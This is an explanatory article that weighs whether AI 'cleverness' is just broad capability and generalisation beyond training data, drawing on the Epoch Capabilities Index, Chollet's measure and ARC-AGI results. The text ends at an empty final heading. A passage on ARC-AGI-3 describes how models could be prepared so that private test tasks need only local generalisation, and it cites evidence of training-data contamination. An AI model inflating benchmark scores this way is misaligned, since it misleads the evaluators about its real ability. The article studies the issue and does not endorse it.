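# Whether apparent cleverness in AI systems is just broad capability and generalisation beyond the training data

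## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce answers, proofs and game moves that competent people call clever. Many of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in reply. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what "clever" means in such cases. Some think a system gives clever answers only because it does well at many kinds of task and can handle problems unlike those it learned from. Others think that cleverness is something more, or that the systems only appear clever.

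Suppose a teacher asks a language model how many matches a knockout tournament with 137 players needs to produce a winner. She expects it to add up the matches in each round, starting with 68 and one player sitting out, then 34, then 17, and so on. The model replies that each match eliminates exactly one player and 136 players must be eliminated, so the tournament needs 136 matches. The teacher has never seen this argument, and she calls it clever. Her reaction is an example of apparent cleverness, which is a competent observer's impression that a system found an ingenious and non-obvious solution. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects real cases, including some in which AI agents found solutions that human experts had not foreseen.

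Several explanations fit what she saw. The model may simply be good at most things, including counting problems. It may have applied what it learned from other problems to a new one. It may have recalled the trick, an old one, from a puzzle book in its training data. It may have tried many approaches and shown her only the one that worked, perhaps with help from its harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and number of attempts. Or it may have a separate knack for finding ingenious approaches that none of this explains. More than one of these could be true.

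The answer alone will not tell the teacher which explanation is right, but a small change to the puzzle might help. If she asks about a league in which everyone plays everyone else once, the correct answer is 9,316, and a model that again replies 136 has reacted to the question's familiar wording. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on nine language models. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he simply rides out on Monday. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones right, while 100 human participants got 50.5% and 80.5% right. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle's text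 from its opening, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of recall, at least for quick answers, since the researchers ran every model with its extended reasoning mode off.

### Capability, distribution and contamination

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as the range of tasks it can perform and how competently it performs them. General capability is how well a system does across many kinds of task, usually summed up in one score. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says tracks models on more than 40 tests.

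Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put the idea into a formula. Let f(t), a number between 0 and 1, be a model's performance on task t, and let Q(t) be the probability with which that task comes up. For a finite list of tasks, the model's generality is then

E = Σ Q(t) · f(t),

the average score with each task weighted by its frequency. No hidden quality called intelligence enters the formula, and Dhar and her co-authors argue that evaluation can do without one. They also show what an average conceals. Two models can have the same mean although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and to tell them apart one has to plot success against difficulty.

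A training distribution is the range of examples a system learned from, together with their frequencies. A model that saw a million knockout tournaments and one league learned from a different distribution than a model that saw equal numbers of each. A problem is in-distribution if it resembles what the training distribution typically yields, and out-of-distribution if it differs systematically. For example, *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) collected corrections to a language model's mistakes on 10×10 mazes and added them to the model's instructions. New 10×10 mazes were then in-distribution for those corrections, and 15×15 mazes from the same generating procedure were out-of-distribution. The corrections also helped substantially on the larger mazes. Success on problems that differ systematically from those in the training distribution is called out-of-distribution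 generalisation.

Learning the training examples does not guarantee success of this kind. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained to learn rules from sequences in which particular symbols always filled particular roles. The researchers then tested the models with the pairings reversed, so a model would fail if it relied on the symbols' usual roles rather than on the rule. Models with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed, while those with larger vocabularies succeeded.

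For a commercial chatbot, the line between familiar and unfamiliar is much harder to draw. *OODBench* (2026) argues that when a model learns from web-scale data, the boundary becomes ill-defined, and what counts as out-of-distribution depends on the model. The tournament puzzle, for example, may be new to one model and familiar to another. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this difficulty by working at a small scale. Its researchers train a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then give it words with typos. The typos are almost certainly new to the model, but this can be established only because all of its training data is known.

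A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring. MBPP, for instance, is a collection of short programming exercises, one of which asks for a function that flattens a nested list. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a benchmark uses a sample of inputs because nobody can test a system on every possible one, and that people often treat the score as evidence of much broader capability. The same work discusses the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that small changes in the choice of tasks, which is the choice of Q in the formula above, can substantially reorder the ranking of methods.

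Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item verbatim, from semantic duplicates, which share its logical core in different words, so a model that learns to solve the copy can also solve the original. They searched about 260GB of text from the public training data of the model Olmo 3. For the list-flattening exercise, they found a differently written program that does the same job. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competition programming benchmark. The best standard filter they tried removed 6.5% of the duplicates.

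When Spiesberger and his colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but stayed flat on a related benchmark. They call this shallow generalisation. The flat result is only weak evidence that the gain was limited to MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark. Still, a model can evidently improve on unseen problems by learning patterns specific to one test, and that falls well short of handling a new kind of problem.

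### What the reduction claims

The reduction is the claim that general capability and out-of-distribution generalisation together explain all apparent cleverness. Philosophers use "reduces to" in a fairly demanding sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, if X reduces to Y, then X does not exist "over and above" Y, and on many accounts Y explains X. Heat, for example, reduces to the kinetic energy of molecules.

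In symbols, let C be how clever observers judge a system's solutions to be, G its general capability and O its out-of-distribution generalisation. Then

C = f(G, O) + r,

where f is whatever function links the quantities and r is the residual, the part of apparent cleverness that capability and generalisation leave unexplained. The reduction says that r is zero, apart from noise in the judgements.

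The claim that apparent cleverness is just broad capability and generalisation is meant to explain cleverness, not to define the word "clever". Similarly, "heat" does not mean "molecular kinetic energy", and it took empirical work to find out what heat is. If the claim about cleverness is true, showing that will also take empirical work.

A correlation between apparent cleverness and general capability would also not be enough to establish the claim. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether benchmarks of AI safety measure anything besides general capability. The paper gives each model a capabilities score, then compares the ranking of models by that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. It takes a close match as a sign that the benchmark probably measures capability. One could apply the same method to ratings of cleverness, but two properties can rise together because a third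 factor drives both. *Safetywashing* reports that the amount of computation used in training accounts for strong correlations in many cases.

A defender of the reduction can count recall and search as capability, since a system that remembers well and tries many approaches will score well on many tasks. But "capability" may then come to mean whatever produces good answers, which would make the reduction true by definition and explain nothing. To avoid this, the defender needs measures of G and O that exclude the clever performances G and O are supposed to explain.

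Someone can accept the reduction and still think AI systems are clever, as the teacher could with her model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes reduction from elimination. If thoughts reduce to brain states, thoughts are as real as brain states. By contrast, doctors eliminated demons from their explanations when they replaced demon possession with mental illness.

### The test of two matched systems

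If two systems were equally capable in general and generalised equally well out of distribution, but differed in cleverness, that would count against reducing cleverness to capability and generalisation. This test relies on the idea of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* illustrates this with watches that leave an assembly line in identical condition. If they match in every physical respect, they cannot differ in how well they keep time.

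One genuine pair would refute the reduction, but failing to find one would not prove it, because most philosophers regard supervenience as necessary but not sufficient for reduction. The principle also has to hold for every system that could exist, so a search through the few dozen leading models of a given year could find no pair by chance, even if the principle is false.

The test is awkward to run in practice. The same observers have to judge both systems and be equally well informed about each, since a system can easily seem intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block recalls a program of some two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The two systems should also have the same profile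 of successes and failures, since systems with the same average score can differ widely on individual tasks.

Matching the systems on generalisation may be harder still. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested two families of language model on several out-of-distribution test sets during additional training. After controlling statistically for performance on familiar material, they checked whether scores on the different test sets rose and fell together. They found no overall trend, and whether two test sets correlated positively or negatively depended strongly on the model. If that holds more widely, O is not a single number, and the experimenter has to match the systems on many kinds of unfamiliar problem at once.

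The riddle experiment shows how easily a defender of the reduction can explain away a seeming counterexample. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops and Gemini 3.1 Pro the smallest. An observer might well call Gemini the cleverer of the two for seeing that there was no trick. But the altered riddles were meant as out-of-distribution problems, so the defender will attribute the gap to generalisation and find nothing left over for cleverness to explain.

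Block imagines programmers who list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. A machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the one it is having, then types the next line. It converses as well as a person but has, in Block's phrase, "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block concludes that behaviour alone does not make a system intelligent and that the processing behind it matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues instead that the machine's deficiency lies in its linguistic behaviour.

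Block uses "intelligent" to mean able to think at all, so his conclusion applies to cleverness only with care. It also weakens the reduction of cleverness to capability and generalisation less than one might expect. The machine's list already contains every conversation, so nothing is out-of-distribution for it and it never generalises. It therefore equals a person in conversational capability but not in generalisation.

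A more realistic pair of systems might solve the same problems, one with a handful of ideas and the other with thousands of special tricks. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) similarly contrasts a gifted mathematician, who does "more with less" by drawing analogies between a few basic ideas, with a vast collection of calculators. Whether this difference would leave a residual depends on whether the system with fewer ideas also did better on new problems, as Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would expect.

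### Four views

The dispute has four main positions. The first is that cleverness is broad capability, so a system looks clever because it is good at most things, including finding ingenious solutions. The second is that cleverness is generalisation, or success on problems unlike those in the training data. This is close to the researcher François Chollet's account of intelligence, which *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) summarises as the ability to accumulate and recombine skills. The third is that cleverness is a further property that scores for capability and generalisation do not measure. The mathematician Terence Tao has proposed one candidate, "general cleverness", meaning the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. The fourth is that the appearance of cleverness is misleading, because it owes more to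 what the observer does not know, such as what was in the training data or how many attempts failed, than to anything the system can do.

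## The view that cleverness is broad capability

People usually call a solution clever when the problem looked hard and they expected the obvious method to fail. A system that is good at most things will solve many such problems, often by a method the observer did not expect. According to the first view, "clever" is just what observers say when a generally capable system solves a hard problem. In the notation C = f(G, O) + r, this means that general capability G explains all of C, and out-of-distribution generalisation O and the residual r add nothing.

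### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gave a formal definition of machine intelligence that fits this view well. They consider an agent acting in an environment, which could be a maze, a card game or a stock market. The agent receives observations and rewards, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its intelligence is the reward it can expect, summed over all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. In symbols,

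Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and μ an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, in some fixed programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a shortest program of 12 bits counts a quarter as much as one with 10.

This is close to the weighted average that Dhar and her co-authors use for generality, but it averages over environments instead of tasks and weights them by simplicity instead of frequency. The agent affects the result only through the reward it collects. Suppose one agent leaves a maze by an ingenious route and another by trying every corridor. If delay reduces reward, the first agent scores higher. If the two collect the same reward in every environment, they have the same intelligence by this measure,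 whatever their methods. Ingenuity therefore raises the score only to the extent that it increases reward, and a separate term for cleverness would count it twice.

The definition also makes G and O hard to separate, because breadth on this scale already includes a good deal of success on new problems. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to work this out from what it observes. An agent that could cope only with a few familiar environments would do badly in nearly all the others, which would lower its total.

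Legg and Hutter justify the weights they give to environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

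Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, either. A search for shorter programs can keep improving an estimate of K(μ) without ever establishing that no shorter program exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable and concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. More fundamentally, Legg and Hutter's definition shows that one can describe intelligence without mentioning cleverness, but whether the systems people find clever are the broadly capable ones is an empirical question.

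### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The closest thing to a working measure of G is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models over long periods, which no single benchmark allows. They explain that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one when both score 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one when both score 100%. Models improve so quickly that their scores don't stay between these extremes for long.

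The method gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

score(m, b) = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score climbs as capability rises above that point.

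On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with capability 150 should score about 73%, because the gap of 10 multiplied by the slope is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. A model at 160 should score about 88%, and one at 170 about 95%. Each 10-point step raises the score by less than the one before because fewer problems are left to get right. With a slope of 0.3, the model at 150 would already score 95%.

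In practice, Ho and colleagues start with only the scores and have to work backwards from them. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have slope 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark must be 20 points more difficult. Model B took only the easy benchmark and scored 50%, which puts it 10 points below A. Model C took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 20 points above A. B and C are therefore 30 points apart, although they have no test in common.

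Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had scores for 1,324 model-benchmark pairs, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and left out models with three or fewer scores. A standard optimisation program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for large values.

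The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, difficulty 0 and slope 1, which put OpenAI's model GPT-5 at about 2.6. For the published index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

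The top score has risen quickly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for roughly a year, and according to Epoch AI no model since has led for as long. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini scored about 137, o1 reached 143 that December, and o3 reached 147 the following April. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

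### From one score to the reduction

A single score would be of little use if models that did well in mathematics did no better than others at programming. Epoch AI therefore measured how far its benchmarks agree using rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in the page's description of the analysis), the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. In its newsletter, Epoch AI interprets this as pointing to "a common factor driving AI capabilities".

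The single score also predicts results on rather different tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues estimated the relation between the score and the time horizon using about 60% of the models with known time horizons, then tested it on the rest. The score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When they used individual benchmarks instead, the median across the 18 with enough data was 62%.

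Someone who thinks cleverness is broad capability can argue that a model's overall score largely predicts how well it will do on a problem, even in a field far from the ones where it has shown its strength. On this view, a problem that needs an ingenious idea is just a hard problem, and a model whose ability is well above the problem's difficulty will usually solve it. An observer who could think only of the obvious method will be impressed, but the argument doesn't need a separate talent for ingenuity to explain the model's success.

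The index's formula illustrates this. On a set of problems that all require an ingenious idea, with difficulty 160 and slope 0.1, a model scoring 140 would solve about 12%, and a model scoring 174 about 80%. The difference comes from a rise in a single score, which would also show up in translation, bookkeeping and everything else the index covers. Someone who tried the first model in 2024 and the second in 2026 might well report instead that AI had acquired a flair for clever solutions.

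An index built to find one dimension cannot show that there are no others, which weakens this otherwise attractive and simple argument. The formula allows each model only one capability value, so it would produce one number per model even if the benchmarks had little in common. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and write that they chose it mainly for simplicity.

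The correlations are better evidence, because they could have turned out low, but they partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. The correlations also rest on few observations, with as few as five models in common for some pairs of benchmarks. The evidence for a single ordering is weaker among models of the same generation. Those comparisons are more relevant to the question of cleverness, because a difference in ingenuity might show up without a large difference in everything else.

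The single score's predictions are also systematically wrong in some cases. Claude models do better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. This pattern looks like specialisation rather than ingenuity. A principal component analysis of much the same data found a second dimension, which also looks like specialisation. A defender of the capability view can accept both findings fairly easily.

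A harder objection to answer is that nobody's judgement of cleverness went into the index. The benchmarks give marks for correct answers, so on the tournament puzzle a model that adds up the matches round by round scores the same as one that counts the eliminated players, though the teacher would call only the second one clever. The capability view works best where success depends on ingenuity, because a model without the idea will fail and score lower. It explains much less about cases where a plodding method would work just as well.

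Chess raises a similar difficulty. Lewis observes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the best chess engines now never lose to people, but more because they avoid mistakes than because they play many superhuman moves. A player has to make a clear error to lose a high-level game, and engines do not make such errors. If the same is true of language models, some of the rise in the index may come from fewer arithmetic slips and misread questions. A more reliable model would then score higher without producing more solutions that strike people as ingenious.

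A fair test would ask competent judges to rate the cleverness of many models' solutions to the same problems, without knowing which model wrote each one. All the solutions would be correct, so that correctness didn't affect the ratings. If models with higher index scores received higher ratings, that would support the capability view much more directly than any correlation between benchmarks. If ratings varied widely among models with the same score, a defender of the view would need another explanation, perhaps how well each model handles unfamiliar problems.

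### Whether capability needs a scale

Lewis's more basic objection to measures like the index is that no existing measure of AI capability provides an interval scale, on which a step of one unit always means the same amount. We need such a scale to say how much better one model is than another. Temperature in degrees Celsius is measured on an interval scale, but exam marks generally aren't. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better. Lewis argues that the same problem applies to AI capability.

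The index's spacing comes from the logistic curve, σ. In the invented example above, the steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are each worth 10 points only because the index uses this curve. With the cumulative normal curve, which has a very similar shape, the second step would be about 9% smaller than the first. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that this is true only by stipulation, because other curves can fit the benchmark data just as well.

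The choice of curve doesn't matter very much by itself. Lewis finds that the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so a different curve would give a similar broad picture. The larger worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Many of those introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The index's faster rise since 2024 could therefore be partly due to the change in benchmarks. The method can distinguish improvements in models from changes in tests only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Lewis considers that assumption dubious, and without it the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

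Time horizons have a proper unit, but treating them as amounts of capability leads to strange conclusions. Lewis quotes 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If those minutes were amounts of capability, the 426-minute step between two consecutive versions would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5.

Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it as a common measure for developers. The figures OpenAI published show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later stages of training that perplexity does not capture. Lewis compares measures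 of this kind to reaction time in people. Reaction time can be measured in exact units and is somewhat related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

Even a perfect measure of how well models answer benchmark questions would not show how those answers relate to the ability we care about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

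All this does not damage the reduction, because the reduction doesn't need to say how much cleverness a given amount of capability produces. It needs two claims about order, that systems never differ in cleverness without differing in capability and that the more capable system generally seems cleverer. If someone stretched the index so that 150 became 200 and 174 became 1,000, while keeping all the models in the same order, systems with equal capability would still be equal. The function f in C = f(G, O) + r would change shape to compensate, and r would stay the same size. Lewis accepts that benchmark scores roughly preserve order, since a model that scores higher on a benchmark is probably better at whatever the benchmark measures.

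This seems to be the right reply, but it has two practical problems. The first is that real models never match exactly. An experimenter has to compare nearly equal ones, and deciding what counts as nearly equal again requires knowing how much a point is worth. Epoch AI's latest method partly solves this by estimating how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A pair with a probability close to 50% might count as matched without any unit of capability. However, a figure near 50% can also mean that there are too few scores to tell the models apart.

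The second problem is that the capability ranking depends on which fields count. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives early overall estimates of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A mathematician could reasonably find Astra cleverer and a programmer Fable, and each verdict would match the capability ranking in that person's field. If defenders of the view could pick the field after hearing the verdict, almost any judgement of cleverness would fit some ranking. The experimenter therefore has to decide how much each field counts before the judges see any solutions.

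## The view that cleverness is generalisation to new problems

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on how well a model answers, regardless of how much practice it needed. Yet practice seems to affect what people call clever. If the teacher with the tournament puzzle learned that her model had trained on thousands of puzzles about counting eliminated players, she would probably be less impressed, even though the answer would be the same. The view that cleverness is generalisation explains her reaction, because it counts a solution as clever only if the problem was new to the system, and she has learned that this one wasn't. On this view, out-of-distribution generalisation (O) explains all apparent cleverness without appeal to general capability.

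### Buying skill with data

Chollet (2019) gives the best-known argument for a view of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, although he writes about intelligence rather than cleverness. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned the game, and we can infer that she could learn many other things. We can't infer this about a strong chess program, because its developers may have written the skill into it or trained it on millions of games. Chollet says that developers can give a system any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so we can learn little from a high score about how well the system itself generalises.

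He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. This efficiency depends on three things besides the skill itself. Priors are what the system already knows about a task before it starts learning, including whatever its developers built in. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not have got from its training examples. It is 0 if the simplest program that handles the examples also handles the test, and close to 1 if that program is almost no help. In a simplified form that leaves out some weights, Chollet's measure is the average over tasks of

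skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar board game and both win 80% of their matches. Each starts with a tenth of the information it needs, so its priors are 0.1. The first practises on ten million games that cover nearly every position it will meet, so its experience is 0.8 and its generalisation difficulty is only 0.1. The second plays fifty games, so its experience is 0.2 and its difficulty is 0.7. The first program scores 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.09, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.87. Although they play equally well, Chollet's measure rates the second as about twenty times as intelligent on this task. These numbers are invented. Nobody could calculate the real ones exactly because, like the weights in Legg and Hutter's definition, they depend on the lengths of shortest programs.

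Some real systems come close to these extremes. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that a small neural network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand visual puzzles, solved 44% of a public test set. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a harder public set, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The program needed very little experience, but Case and Danger gave it pattern-matchers for basic visual concepts, which Chollet's formula counts as priors.

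One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but does not accept that it is all there is to intelligence. There is more reason to doubt that cleverness is just efficient learning. Someone who masters bookkeeping in a week learns remarkably fast, but her bookkeeping may not be ingenious.

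### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation doesn't generalise at all, since nothing in the game can be new to it. Local generalisation is success on new examples of a familiar task, as when a program trained on thousands of labelled photographs tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans and perhaps some other animals had this ability, and that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short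 of broad generalisation.

Local generalisation is success within the training distribution, so it does not count towards O. A test can consist entirely of unseen problems and still measure only local generalisation. The gain that Spiesberger and his colleagues found on unseen MuSR items was local generalisation, because the training used copies of other items from the same benchmark.

Chollet adds that we should ask whether a problem was new to the developers as well as to the system. If an engineer studies a type of puzzle and writes a method for solving it into a program, much of the credit for the solutions belongs to the engineer, even if the program was never given a puzzle of that type before. Chollet calls success on problems that were new to both "developer-aware generalization". A test of it has to keep its problems secret from the people who build the systems.

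### The grid puzzles

Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, maintains it and its successors. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In a simple task of this type, the first example might show a blue square outline on a black background, with the inside turned yellow in the output. The second example has two blue squares, one with a gap in its side, and only the unbroken square turns yellow inside, so the rule can't be "fill every square". In the third example, an unbroken green outline with an irregular shape also turns yellow inside, so neither the outline's colour nor its shape matters. The test grid is larger and contains five outlines in various colours, two of them with gaps. The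 solver should fill the three unbroken outlines with yellow.

A person sees this almost at once. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour, and must produce the whole output in the same form. The task requires the idea of inside and outside, but no language or specialist knowledge. That idea is part of what Chollet calls core knowledge, the basic concepts of objects, space and number that people acquire very early. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one does not solve another. Official scores come from tasks that the Foundation keeps private.

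ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but often combines several rules in one task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the next version, reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average task in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2. The best models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Scores on private tasks have risen similarly in the Foundation's yearly contest, in which entrants build systems specially for the test. The winning system scored 24% in 2025, and ARC Prize put its cost at $0.20 per task. The 2026 winner scored 91.25% without internet access, according to its makers' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

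The Foundation questions what these scores show. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for the test's private tasks without seeing them. The model invents new grid tasks, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, then after millions of rounds the model has seen tasks close to almost any of them, and solving them takes only local generalisation.

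The designers believe this has happened with the leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the standard ARC colours for those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, but much weaker evidence of how much that training raised its score, since the public tasks and their colours are widely available online.

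### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and only several levels later discover that two blocks of the same colour open a door. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

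The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for the yearly contest. The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. They also checked whether new games were too similar to old ones. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

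Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten solved every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

Scores depend on the number of actions as well as on success. For each completed level, the score is

(h / a)²,

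where h is the number of actions that a typical successful person took on first meeting the level and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs 40 actions where a person needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking costs nothing by this measure, since only moves in the game count as actions.

The best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The squared penalty for slow play cannot alone explain a score this low. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would have scored about 4%. Opus 4.6 must therefore have failed to finish most levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

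Scores then rose quickly. On 3 September 2026 the Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra, one for each of the Foundation's current harnesses (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports newer scores from the Foundation's announcement of 4 December.

| Date of result (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
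| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | no result |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | no result |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no result |

The Foundation had no named harness in March. It gave each model a five-sentence prompt and carried the model's replies over from turn to turn, a setup close to the current Standard harness.

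### How much the harness explains

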